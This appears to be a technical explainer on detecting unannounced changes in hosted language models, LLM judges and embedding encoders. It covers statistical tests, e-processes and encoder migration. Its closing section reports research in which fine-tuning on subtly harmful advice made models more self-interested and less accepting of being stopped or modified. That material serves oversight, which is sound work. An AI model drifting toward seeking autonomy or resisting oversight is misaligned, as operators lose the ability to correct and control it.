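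Passing the test doesn't prove that the weights are unaltered. Together AI disclosed that it used quantisation, yet its endpoints passed every test. (The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and that the company did not see the results before publication.) Each audit cost less than $1.

A failed test doesn't necessarily mean that the answers got worse. On a set of programming problems, the size of the discrepancy between two endpoints explained only 39 per cent of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. Some pairs had very different wording but similar accuracy, often because both got nearly every problem wrong in different ways.

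### Counting words and scoring with an old model

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) reduced each text to a single feature, such as its word count or how positive it sounds, and compared two batches of texts with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each value of the feature, the test compares the share of texts at or below it in the two batches, then takes the largest gap. If 40 per cent of the replies in March have 80 words or fewer and 70 per cent do in June, the gap at 80 words is 0.30.

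Another feature was perplexity under GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Perplexity is high when the model assigns low probabilities to the words of a text. GPT-2 serves here as a fixed reference, as a pinned encoder does.

Mean perplexity was unreliable when a batch contained text from two models. The mean was 7.46 for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and 5.83 for its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Replacing 1 per cent of the older model's texts with the newer one's should have lowered the mean very slightly, but the reported value rose to 8.95, which is too high to be an average of the two. The order of the texts may have caused this, since the program might have used earlier texts as context for later ones.

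Dima and colleagues compared the distributions of individual texts and found a gap of 0.365 between the two models' complete sets. If two otherwise identical batches differ by 4 percentage points in their share of text from the newer model, the expected gap is 0.365 × 0.04 = 0.015, which matches what they measured. With 22,000 texts in each batch, this gap was just large enough to be significant at the 5 per cent level. A difference of 1 percentage point gave a gap of 0.003 or 0.004, which was much too small to be significant.

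They also included embeddings. They converted each text with the small Sentence-BERT model and then used a program called UMAP to compress the 384 numbers to one. The table shows how often each feature distinguished two batches of 22,000 texts that differed by a given amount:

| Feature | 10 points | 5 points | 3 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Sentiment | 100% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
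| Embedding, compressed to one number | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Word count did far better, but these two models were easy to tell apart by length, since the newer one's texts averaged about 284 tokens and the older one's 107. Compression had also discarded most of the information in the encoder's output. The result is a good reason to track word counts, which take almost no computation, but it is little evidence of how a full embedding comparison would have done.

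In another experiment, Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 write book reviews and added a line to its standing instructions. One version told it to ignore the statement that it was the "darkest and saddest LLM ever", and the other used the same wording with "brightest and happiest". Reading the reviews didn't reveal the difference, but the test detected both changes with 3,000 reviews in each set. Average sentiment fell from 0.584 to 0.420 with the sad version and to 0.480 with the happy one. An operator could easily have guessed wrong when predicting sentiment from the change in instructions, or when inferring that change from the fall in sentiment alone.

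### One token an hour

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes in a language-model service from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Some services return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities. The paper's program sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities. It repeats this several times, averages the value for each token, and compares the averages with those from another period.

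The values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because a server processes several customers' requests together. A permutation test accounts for this fluctuation. The method is cheap because each reply contains up to 20 precise numbers, whereas an ordinary reply shows only the chosen token.

Chauvin and colleagues altered five models in 58 ways each, some of them tiny, such as a single step of extra training:

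| Method | ROC AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges for log probabilities and the algebra questions overlap, so log probabilities may not be more accurate, but the difference in cost is clear. The task was harder for Model Equality Testing here than in its original paper, because many of these changes were smaller.

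The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Testing this often creates many chances for false alarms, so they set a very strict rule. They compared each set of 24 successive readings with the previous 24 and flagged a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average difference and also large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

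Nobody knows how many of these suspected changes were real. When asked about earlier ones, two providers didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of those two, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. Like any rolling comparison, the rule also misses gradual change, but this is probably acceptable for detecting model replacements, which tend to happen all at once.

A confirmed change might still be trivial. On one endpoint the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the service converts numbers back into text. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also misses changes that don't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

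The main obstacle is access. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

### Prompts with two equally likely answers

In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues removed that requirement with a method that needs only the output tokens. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are nearly tied as the most probable reply.

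Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. The model gives each token a score, and at temperature T, a token that scores Δ higher than another is exp(Δ/T) times as likely to be picked. If a tiny change to the model gives one of two tied tokens a lead of 0.01, its share of the replies at a temperature of 1 rises only from 50 to 50.2 per cent. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99 per cent, so a prompt that used to produce both tokens now almost always produces one.

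Exact ties between the two most likely next tokens should almost never happen, but rounding and fluctuations on busy servers make them fairly common. To find them, the program sends very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce different replies. If the two tokens are equally likely, three attempts reveal both 75 per cent of the time. The program found at least one such prompt on 73 to 78 per cent of 131 endpoints, depending on how many prompts it tried and whether it paid for extra reasoning.

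It then records 50 replies to each of five border inputs and later checks three new replies to each. This method reached an AUC of 0.9 on a similar set of altered models, and running it hourly costs about $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only output text, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, cost $67 and reached an AUC of 0.88.

In real use, the researchers monitored 53 inexpensive endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified 8 changes. Together AI's public changelog independently confirms one of them, showing that the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one on 29 January. This is better evidence than the earlier study had, though the other seven changes lack such direct confirmation. The method counted a change only if it followed at least four stable days and lasted at least four more, so it would have missed any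 change near the beginning or end of the 23 days.

### What each signal answers

The methods differ most in what a customer needs in order to use them:

| Method | What it needs | Typical cost | Main detection result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from the service and from a trusted copy or an earlier date | Under $1 per audit | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the published weights |
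| Text features | Thousands of comparable texts | About $37 for 11,000 new texts | Word count usually detected a difference of 3 points with 11,000 texts |
| Log probabilities | A service that returns them | $0.14 a year, hourly | AUC of 0.915; 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints |
| Border inputs | Output tokens, low temperature, suitable prompts | $2.20 a year, hourly | AUC of 0.9; 8 changes on 53 endpoints |

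The $37 estimate assumes 284 tokens per text and the log-probability study's price of $12 per million output tokens. A customer who counts the words in live replies pays nothing extra, but must allow for changes in what users ask.

Token-level tests are the best way to find out whether the service has changed. They send a prompt as short as "x" directly to the rented model, so the shop's instructions, documents and customers can't affect the results. A clear change in the results therefore points to the provider. For the same reason, these tests miss a mistake in the shop's own refund document.

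An embedding comparison can suggest whether the meaning of the answers has changed. None of these studies tested full embeddings against token-level methods on the same unannounced changes, so it isn't known how small a model change embeddings would detect. Embeddings would probably miss many changes that a border input reveals. Missing them may not matter to a shop if its customers still get the same advice in slightly different words.

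To keep costs low, the shop can run a token-level test every hour and, only after an alert, send the probe questions through the whole assistant and compare the embeddings of its answers with the stored ones. If the embeddings have shifted, a reviewer still has to judge whether the new answers are worse. The shop can give the reviewer old and new answers to the same questions, undated and in random order, and ask which are correct.

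## Telling a changed agent from a changed scorer

A falling score shows a change in the agent only if the scorer has stayed the same. If the shop's average drops from 0.80 to 0.74 overnight, the assistant may be giving different answers, or the program that scores them may have changed (scorer drift). If the shop mistakes one for the other, it may withdraw a sound assistant or keep a faulty one in service.

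*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a method for telling whether the agent or the scorer has changed. The scorer in that study is a judge, a language model that reads and rates each answer. Companies often rent their judges, so a provider can replace the scorer as quietly as it can the agent's own model.

### Two hundred answers that never change

Li's method relies on check texts (Li calls them anchors), which stay fixed and which the judge scores repeatedly. Each consists of an old question and answer, along with people's ratings of the answer. Before monitoring starts, the operator sets aside 200 check texts and has the judge score them all. During monitoring, after every five new outputs from the agent, the program picks one of the 200 at random and sends it to the current judge.

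The agent writes a new answer to a probe question each time, but a check text fixes both the question and the answer, so its score doesn't depend on the agent or on what customers ask. The score changes only if the judge's model, scoring prompt or settings change.

Each time the judge re-scores an answer, the program subtracts the human rating from the judge's score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If people rated an answer 0.75 and the judge gives it 0.70, the gap is −0.05. If the judge later gives the same answer 0.60, the gap is −0.15. The test only checks whether the average gap has changed since the start, so the judge's scores don't have to match the human ratings.

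The human ratings cancel out of that comparison because they are the same before and after. In the example, the change is −0.10 whatever rating people gave. An operator without human ratings could therefore store the judge's first scores and compare later scores with them. The operator needs human ratings to know which version of the judge is closer to people's opinions.

### The three verdicts

A second monitor follows the live outputs. A cheap judge scores all of them, and the main judge scores 30 per cent. The monitor tracks every combination of topic and measure separately, such as helpfulness in creative writing, and raises an alarm when the evidence shows that an average has fallen more than 0.05 below its baseline. Separate tracking matters because a monitor that pooled the topics never detected the change when Li made answers slightly worse in only one topic.

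The program combines the alarms from the two monitors into a verdict:

- "None" means that neither monitor has raised an alarm.
- "Judge" means that the check texts have raised an alarm, and did so before the live monitor or at most W outputs after it.
- "System" means that the live monitor has raised an alarm and the check texts have not followed within W outputs.

The guard width W is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the live scores, and the live monitor may raise an alarm first. Suppose W is 300 and the live monitor raises an alarm at output 700. The verdict is "judge" if the check texts trigger an alarm at output 900, but "system" if they trigger one only at output 1,050.

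The rule never returns "both". If the judge has changed, the live scores are no longer trustworthy, so the verdict is "judge" even if the agent has also got worse. The operator then has to restore or replace the judge and examine the agent again. After a false alarm from the check texts, every alarm about the agent also counts as "judge" until somebody resets the monitor.

### Why repeated ordinary tests raise false alarms

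An operator will want to look at the check texts after every re-scoring, but ordinary tests are designed for one look. Each extra look adds a chance of a false alarm, as does testing several measures at once. With 27 independent looks at the 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 75 per cent.

Li tried this with a rolling z-test, which compares the average of the latest gaps with the baseline and raises an alarm if the difference is too large to be chance. A stream of 1,200 outputs includes 240 re-scorings, and the program repeated the test after each one. Successive tests share most of their data, so they are far from independent. Even so, the z-test raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of drift-free streams on one dataset and 67 per cent on the other. Li calls the z-test the industry default but cites no survey of what companies use.

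A much stricter threshold, like the one used for the hourly log-probability tests, reduces the false alarms but misses smaller changes.

### Betting that the judge has changed

Li uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that an operator may check at any time. It works like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and, before each re-scoring, bets that the judge has become harsher. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the gambler shouldn't expect a profit. So if the gambler's money grows a lot, the judge has probably changed.

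The program first rescales each gap so that it lies between 0 and 1:

g = (judge's score − human rating + 1) / 2

Let b be the average of g for the original judge over all the check texts. After each re-scoring, the program updates the gambler's wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (b − g))

The number λ is the size of the bet. The program sets it using only earlier gaps and caps it so that the wealth can't become negative. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient, using g − b in place of b − g.

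Suppose the original judge agreed with people on average, so b is 0.5. The current judge gives 0.50 to an answer that people rated 0.75, so g is (0.50 − 0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.375. With λ = 0.4, the wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 1.05.

Ville's inequality limits how often an unchanged judge can make the gambler rich:

P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

If a large crowd of gamblers each start with $1, play a fair game and stop if they reach $100, no more than 1 in 100 will ever get there. If more did, the crowd would have more than $1 each on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The method is useful here because this bound covers the whole life of the monitor, however often the operator looks, whereas a 5 per cent threshold covers one test.

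One of Li's datasets has five measures, and each needs two gamblers, one for each direction of change. With a threshold of 100, each of the ten gamblers has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, so the chance that any of them does is at most 10 per cent.

In an idealised case without noise, each re-scoring multiplies the wealth by 1.05. The wealth is 1.05⁹⁴ ≈ 98 after 94 re-scorings and about 103 after 95, which passes the threshold. At one re-scoring for every five outputs, 95 re-scorings take 475 outputs.

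Real gaps vary, which reduces the gambler's money, since a 10 per cent gain followed by a 10 per cent loss leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The program therefore bets more when past gaps have been large and consistent. When Li lowered the judge's scores by about 0.25, the alarm came after a median of 120 outputs, or 24 re-scorings, so the gambler's money grew by an average factor of about 1.21 per re-scoring. Switching the judge to a real new model changed the scores less and took 498 outputs to detect, close to the idealised case.

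Li's changes all came after 300 outputs. If the program sets λ from the entire history, as the paper's description suggests, it would probably take longer to detect a change after a year without one, because a few new gaps hardly alter an average of thousands. Starting a new e-process every month would avoid this. But each new e-process has its own 10 per cent allowance for a false alarm, so the operator would have to accept about one false alarm a year or raise the threshold.

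### Results on two datasets

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a collection of assistant answers with human ratings, and on TL;DR, a collection of summaries. The judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li ran 60 streams of 1,200 outputs for each condition. If a stream included a change, it came at output 300.

Two of the judge changes used real models. In one, Li replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores on nearly every measure, by up to 0.07. In the other, the model stayed the same but had a stricter prompt, with instructions to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. The stricter prompt lowered most averages by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR.

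| Condition and correct verdict | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New model as judge: "judge" | 60/60 | 50/60 |
| Stricter prompt, guard width 50: "judge" | 91/120 | 115/120 |
| Stricter prompt, guard width 150: "judge" | 102/120 | 119/120 |
| Stricter prompt, guard width 300: "judge" | 110/120 | 120/120 |
| Agent got worse, judge unchanged: "system" | 41/60 | 56/60 |
| Nothing changed: "none" | 58/60 | 58/60 |

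The remaining ten streams with the new model on TL;DR ended in "none", so the method missed the change but didn't blame the agent. (Li's abstract gives the TL;DR result for the stricter prompt as 240 out of 240, but the paper's own table contains only 120 such streams.)

In half of the 120 streams with the stricter prompt, the agent also got worse, and Li counts a verdict of "judge" as correct there. On HelpSteer2, 53 of the 110 correct verdicts at guard width 300 came from such streams. An operator following these verdicts would rightly check the judge but would not learn that the agent had got worse too.

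Widening the guard improved the verdicts without adding false alarms, but each verdict takes longer. A team with 100 outputs a day would have to wait three days after an alarm before it could rule out the judge as the cause.

Li also cautions that the lack of wrong verdicts with the new model is partly built into the test. The live monitor reacts only to falling scores, and the new model mostly raised them, so the monitor could hardly have attributed the change to the agent. The stricter prompt is the real test of attribution. A lenient judge does harm by hiding a decline in the agent's answers, and then only the check texts reveal that anything has changed.

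All of these streams are simulated. The judge scored each of the 1,498 items in a dataset once before and once after each change, and the program drew the streams from those stored scores. The 60 streams show how the method performs across different orders and samples, but they represent only two real changes, both to judges from one provider. A live judge may also give the same answer different scores on two calls, which would make the baseline slightly wrong. Scoring every check text several times at the start would reduce that error.

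### Too few re-scorings

The method often gives the wrong verdict when the check texts are too slow to reveal a change in the judge. Li repeated the test in which the judge's scores dropped by about 0.25, using 50 check texts instead of 200 and re-scoring one for every 20 outputs instead of every five, with a guard width of 50. Only the judge had changed in 60 streams from each dataset, but the verdict was "system" in 48 of them on HelpSteer2 and 58 on TL;DR. The live monitor had raised its alarm roughly 300 outputs before the check texts did. With the original schedule, the verdict was wrong in none of the HelpSteer2 streams and five of the TL;DR streams.

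The sparse schedule also detected the new model in only 4 of 60 streams on each dataset, because the 900 outputs after the change include just 45 re-scorings, too few for the e-process to accumulate enough wealth. If its wealth grew by about 4.7 per cent per re-scoring, the rate implied by the main HelpSteer2 result, it would reach only about 8.

Li reduced the number of check texts and the frequency of re-scoring together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Frequency probably matters more for detection speed, because each re-scoring uses one check text regardless of the set's size. A larger set covers more kinds of answer, but the method still pools all topics, so Li warns that it is weaker at detecting a judge that has changed only on certain answers, such as those containing code.

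Re-scoring is fairly cheap. At Li's price of $0.00156 per call, one check text for every five outputs adds about $0.31 per 1,000 outputs.

### Comparison with Page-Hinkley

Page-Hinkley is a standard method from 1954 for detecting a change in an average. It adds up how far each value exceeds the baseline, after subtracting a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the sum rises above its lowest point by a set threshold. If the gap grows by 0.03 and the allowance is 0.01, the sum rises by 0.02 per re-scoring and reaches a threshold of 1 after 50 re-scorings. The operator has to choose the threshold using drift-free data. Li used 60 extra streams for this, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

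The table gives HelpSteer2 first and TL;DR second:

| Method | False alarms | New model detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |
| Page-Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |

On HelpSteer2, Page-Hinkley raised alarms no more often after the switch to the new model than when nothing had changed. Its threshold also has to be set on extra streams and suits only streams of the same length, because a longer stream is more likely to produce a false alarm by chance. The e-process needs neither extra streams nor a fixed length.

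The e-process's 97 per cent for the new model is 58 of 60 streams, compared with 60 of 60 in the earlier result. This is probably because two alarms came before the change, and this comparison doesn't count them. The same rule explains the z-test's figures. On HelpSteer2 it raised an alarm in all 60 streams, but 16 of those alarms came before the change.

### What to do about a changed judge

An alarm from the check texts doesn't show whether the new judge is usable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of judges on machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, so the newer version was not reliably stricter.

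The average score can also hide a much larger problem. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 per cent of 300 proposals the same score, yet wrote a specific explanation for each one. An operator using it to monitor an agent could see almost no change in the scores, whatever the agent did. Gemma 4 and Gemma 3 gave similar average scores on 220 proposals, but Gemma 4 scored weak proposals much lower and strong ones higher. Li's e-process tracks averages, so it could miss a change like the one from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4.

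Zhang and Yang propose scoring a set of 48 check texts with both versions, which takes about 200 calls, and looking for three kinds of change:

| What changed | Evidence in the check texts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | More than half get the same score, or good and flawed ones barely differ | Don't use the new judge |
| Order | Items change places more than they do between two runs of one version | Score everything again, or keep the old judge |
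| Level | Scores rise or fall, but the order holds | Adjust the scores |

Adjusting the scores removes less of the difference between versions than it seems to. For Qwen and Gemma, a linear correction removed less than 8 per cent of the variation in the two versions' score differences on individual proposals. A corrected weekly average may be good enough for a chart, but whether a single answer triggers an alert can still depend on which version is used.

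Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of the data, but the procedure then gave sensible diagnoses for two new pairs of judges. The Mistral judge that failed on proposals still separated good code reviews from bad ones, so the check texts have to resemble the agent's real outputs.

### Check texts for an encoder

Li tested only judges, so applying the idea to encoders is an inference from that study. Encoders should be easier to check, because a pinned encoder's vectors for the same text vary only by rounding. The operator can store the vectors for 50 check texts, embed the texts again every day, and compare the results.

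The operator should first measure the normal rounding differences by embedding the check texts perhaps 20 times on each machine in use. If the cosine between two runs never falls below 0.99999, a value of 0.98 is a clear sign of change and no e-process is necessary. A single text would be enough to detect an unrelated encoder, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space have a cosine close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.036.

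Fifty texts are still better than one, because a change may affect only some kinds of text. An update might cut off long texts earlier or handle tables differently. The set should include short and long answers, every language the agent uses, and any code or tables it produces. A provider may also move customers to a new version gradually. If 10 per cent of requests go to the new version, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one of 22 separate requests will reach it.

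It helps to store each check text's drift score along with its vector, because the two together narrow down the cause when live scores or alerts change:

| Check-text vectors | Check-text scores | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Usually changed | The encoder, or the way the program prepares the text |
| Same | Changed | The reference points, for instance sentences edited after user feedback |
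| Same | Same | The agent, its inputs or the alert threshold |

In the last case, probe questions can separate a changed agent from changed inputs.

The check is also fast enough to remove most of the race in Li's method. The small Sentence-BERT model takes 8 milliseconds per text, so 50 check texts take 0.4 seconds. After each drift alert, the program can rerun them to confirm that the encoder is unchanged, before anyone investigates the agent.

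### Identical vectors, different meaning

An encoder can pass this check every day while its scores become less useful. Suppose the shop expands to Spain. In English, good answers score 0.80 on average and bad ones 0.65, so a threshold of 0.70 separates them fairly well. In Spanish, good answers score 0.62 and bad ones 0.60, because the reference points are in English and the encoder handles Spanish poorly. The program now flags most Spanish answers, good or bad. Adding a Spanish check text would not expose the problem, because the encoder would return the same vector for it every time.

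New topics and formats can do the same. If the assistant begins to answer in tables instead of paragraphs, similarity to the old answers may fall even though customers get the same information. To find out whether a lower score still means a worse answer, the operator needs people to label recent outputs without seeing the scores. The operator can then calculate the AUC separately for each language, topic and format. The sample should include outputs that triggered no alert, or the operator won't find missed failures.

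The labels also go out of date. Li notes that a judge may seem to drift from the human ratings when in fact the standard has changed. After the shop replaces its refund policy, an answer that people approved in March may be wrong in June, and someone has to relabel it.

### Hosted encoders and their shutdown dates

An operator can use a downloaded encoder for as long as they keep the file and a machine that can run it, but the provider decides when a rented encoder is shut down. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 6 July 2023 that it would retire 16 first-generation embedding models, and it shut them down on 4 January 2024, just under six months later.

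OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown. Its list of upcoming shutdowns in November 2026 included no embedding models. In May 2026 the company still sold Ada-002, which OpenAI's *text-embedding-ada-002* describes as an older model.

Google's retirement dates vary by service. As of May 2026, Google Cloud planned to retire text-embedding-004 and text-embedding-005 on 1 April 2027 and had announced no date for gemini-embedding-001. The separate Gemini API had already shut down text-embedding-004 on 14 January 2026, according to AI Tools History Archive's *Google text-embedding-004*, which cites Google's schedule. Some customers, who seem to have missed the announcement, asked on Google's developer forum why their requests had stopped working (*404 Not Found error for embedding-001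 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API*, 2026).

Google Cloud states that requests to a retired model fail. The error is inconvenient but safe, because nobody mistakes it for drift in the agent. The greater risk is that the monitoring program responds by switching to another encoder, which can change the scores and look like drift.

Hosted judges may change less visibly. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reports that on 1 December 2026 Google announced automatic routing for some of its generative models. If the routing sends requests for an old model to a newer one, a judge's scores could change without any error message.

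### Why vectors from two versions do not mix

Each encoder arranges directions in its own way. Suppose the old encoder gives refund answers the vector (1, 0) and delivery answers (0, 1), while the new one gives refund answers (0, 1) and delivery answers (−1, 0). Both separate the two subjects equally well, and the new vectors are the old ones rotated by 90 degrees. But if the program compares new vectors with the old refund reference, a perfect refund answer scores 0 instead of 1, and it exactly matches the old delivery reference. Both encoders return two numbers, so the calculation runs without an error.

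Real encoders rarely differ only by a rotation. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) compared two versions of the BGE encoder, v1 and v1.5, by searching a collection embedded with v1.5 using queries embedded with each version. It concluded that the versions are incompatible in practice. The software company Apidog warns that Google's gemini-embedding-001 and Gemini Embedding 2 are also incompatible.

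Those two Google models also handle lists differently. According to Google's *Embeddings*, the older one can return a separate vector for each text in a list, whereas the newer one combines several inputs into a single vector. A shop that sends 100 replies in one request could get one combined vector and miss the few bad replies among them.

### Mapping new vectors onto old ones

Companies with large search collections have a strong reason to avoid embedding everything again, and researchers have developed maps that translate between encoders. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) trains a small map on texts embedded with both versions. The simplest kind, orthogonal Procrustes, looks for the rotation or reflection R that brings the new vectors closest to the old ones:

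minimise the sum over texts of |R × new vector − old vector|²

In the refund example, R turns every new vector back by 90 degrees, so the old references work again. *Drift-Adapter* also tests two more flexible maps, one of them a small neural network.

The results for search are good. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) reports that *Drift-Adapter* achieved 95 to 99 per cent of full re-embedding's recall, in under 10 microseconds per query. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a linear map from new vectors to old ones that caused no measurable loss in live tests. The map was worth building because moving every dependent program to the new vectors could take months.

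Drift scoring needs more precision than search. A map could lower every cosine by 0.02 without reordering the ten best search results, but 0.02 was the alert limit in the shop's weekly chart. Fitting a rotation also takes roughly as many varied pairs of vectors as each vector has dimensions, so 50 check texts are too few for an encoder that returns 768-dimensional vectors.

Most operators of a drift monitor can embed all their text again with the new encoder, because they have far less of it than a search company. At the prices given in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, embedding a baseline of 10,000 answers with 300 tokens each would cost $0.06 with OpenAI's small encoder and $0.39 with its large one. A map between the old and new encoders' vectors is useful mainly when a company has kept the old vectors but deleted the texts. To fit the map, the company has to embed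 other texts with both encoders before the old one shuts down.

### Moving to a new encoder

The safest time to change encoders is while the old one still works and the agent is stable. OpenAI advises customers who replace any of its models to run representative requests through both and compare the results first. For a drift monitor, the change involves five steps:

1. Run both encoders on the same live outputs for a few weeks, and keep using the old scores for alerts.
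2. Embed the reference texts and the original baseline again with the new encoder, and recalculate any centres.
3. Set new thresholds from the new baseline scores.
4. Score a set of labelled good and bad answers with both encoders, to check that the new one still catches the failures that matter.
5. Store the new vectors of the check texts, and record the date of the change.

Skipping the third step can make the monitor useless. Suppose the old encoder gave baseline outputs an average score of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the shop set its threshold two standard deviations lower, at 0.70. The new encoder gives the same outputs an average of 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the scores follow a bell curve, the old threshold would now flag more than 99 per cent of good answers, and the equivalent new threshold is 0.56. If the new encoder gave higher scores instead, the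 old threshold would almost never trigger an alert. When OpenAI released its later encoders, a user's post on its forum, *New embedding models and API updates*, also advised setting new thresholds.

The baseline in the second step should be the original one, so that earlier drift doesn't become part of the baseline. If the shop also embeds its stored outputs from earlier months, it can redraw the whole chart on the new scale, without a jump on the day of the change.

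During the weeks when both encoders are running, one will flag some outputs that the other lets through. These are good outputs to give to a reviewer.

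## How small a drift a test can detect

Even if the scorer hasn't changed, a test can be too imprecise to detect the drift an operator cares about. Suppose the shop's weekly mean falls from 0.80 to 0.79. Before looking for a cause, the shop needs to know how much the mean varies when nothing has changed, and how large a fall the test would probably detect.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University treats a questionnaire like a laboratory scale, which a technician checks by weighing the same object twice and then an object of known weight. The method uses a language model to label each reply rather than embeddings, but its error calculation also works for an embedding score.

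### Asking the same model twice

The main set of questions, on self-interest, tests whether a model turns down resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't need. It has 30 questions in six wordings each, or 180 prompts. A second set of the same size tests whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and a third contains 35 harmful requests. The scorer labels each reply aligned or not aligned, and counts hedged replies as not aligned. Drift is the difference, in percentage points, between two versions' shares of aligned replies.

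Each version answers every prompt twice. Any difference between the two sets of answers is noise, because the model is the same. Across 40 versions and settings, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest. The 95 per cent interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan also had the scorer relabel 600 replies, and it gave the same label 98.5 per cent of the time. The scorer accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability in the main comparisons, and the models' randomness accounted for most of the rest. Adding questions therefore improves precision more than a better scorer would.

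Asking the same question twice in one run can't reveal differences between runs. The same unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points across rented servers, so an operator should also repeat the test on another day and another machine.

Bugs in the monitoring software can also look like drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), an earlier study that supplied much of the method, included a test condition that used different code but in theory left the model's outputs unchanged. This condition exposed two defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. The shop can run a similar check by passing a second sample of baseline answers through the whole monitor as if they were new.

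### The detection limit

Kaplan defines the detection limit as the smallest drift that the test would find 80 per cent of the time:

detection limit = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

A measured change has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. If the true drift were exactly that large, random error would put about half of the measurements below the threshold. For 80 per cent of measurements to exceed the threshold, the true drift has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 standard errors in total.

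The table gives the limits, in percentage points, for two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an operator can switch this off. Llama 3.1 8B has no reasoning phase.

| Model and setting | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
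| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

For the self-interest questions, Kaplan's summary gives limits of about 3 points for a stable model and 6 to 11 for noisier ones. The limits for harmful requests are much higher. The limits differ between models mainly because yes-or-no answers vary most when yes and no are about equally common. If a share p of replies is aligned, the variance is p × (1 − p), which is about 0.05 for Qwen with reasoning on (95 per cent aligned) and 0.23 for Llama (63 per cent).

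Halving the smallest drift a test can detect takes four times as many questions. For Llama, reducing it from 10.8 points to 5 would take about 140 questions instead of 30.

Medical laboratories set detection limits in a similar way, but they also measure a low-concentration sample several times. *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics* describes this as a better method because limits based only on blank samples are often too low. Kaplan calculated the limits from standard errors after the experiments and didn't repeatedly test a drift close to the limit. With reasoning off, the test missed a drift of 4.7 points and detected one of 15.0, but no drift was measured between them, so the calculated limit of 8.0 hasn't been confirmed by experiment.

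### Bad advice in known doses

To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on answers to 6,000 medical questions, some correct and others subtly harmful. Kaplan varied only the share of harmful answers, keeping the questions and the amount of training the same.

The reference is a version of the model trained only on correct answers, because even harmless training can change a model. After training on correct medical advice, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests was 19 percentage points lower than the original model's. Using the original as the reference would have made that drop look like an effect of training on harmful answers.

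An average can hide drift in individual behaviours. In an earlier trial of seven kinds of behaviour, training Qwen on entirely harmful advice lowered its overall score by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, which showed no clear drift. But its score for self-interest worsened by about 18 points and its score for acceptance of oversight by about 16, although the second result was borderline.

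Picking the largest of seven changes tends to exaggerate its size, so Kaplan wrote new questions for those two kinds of behaviour and retested both. With the new questions, the drift in self-interest was 12 points.

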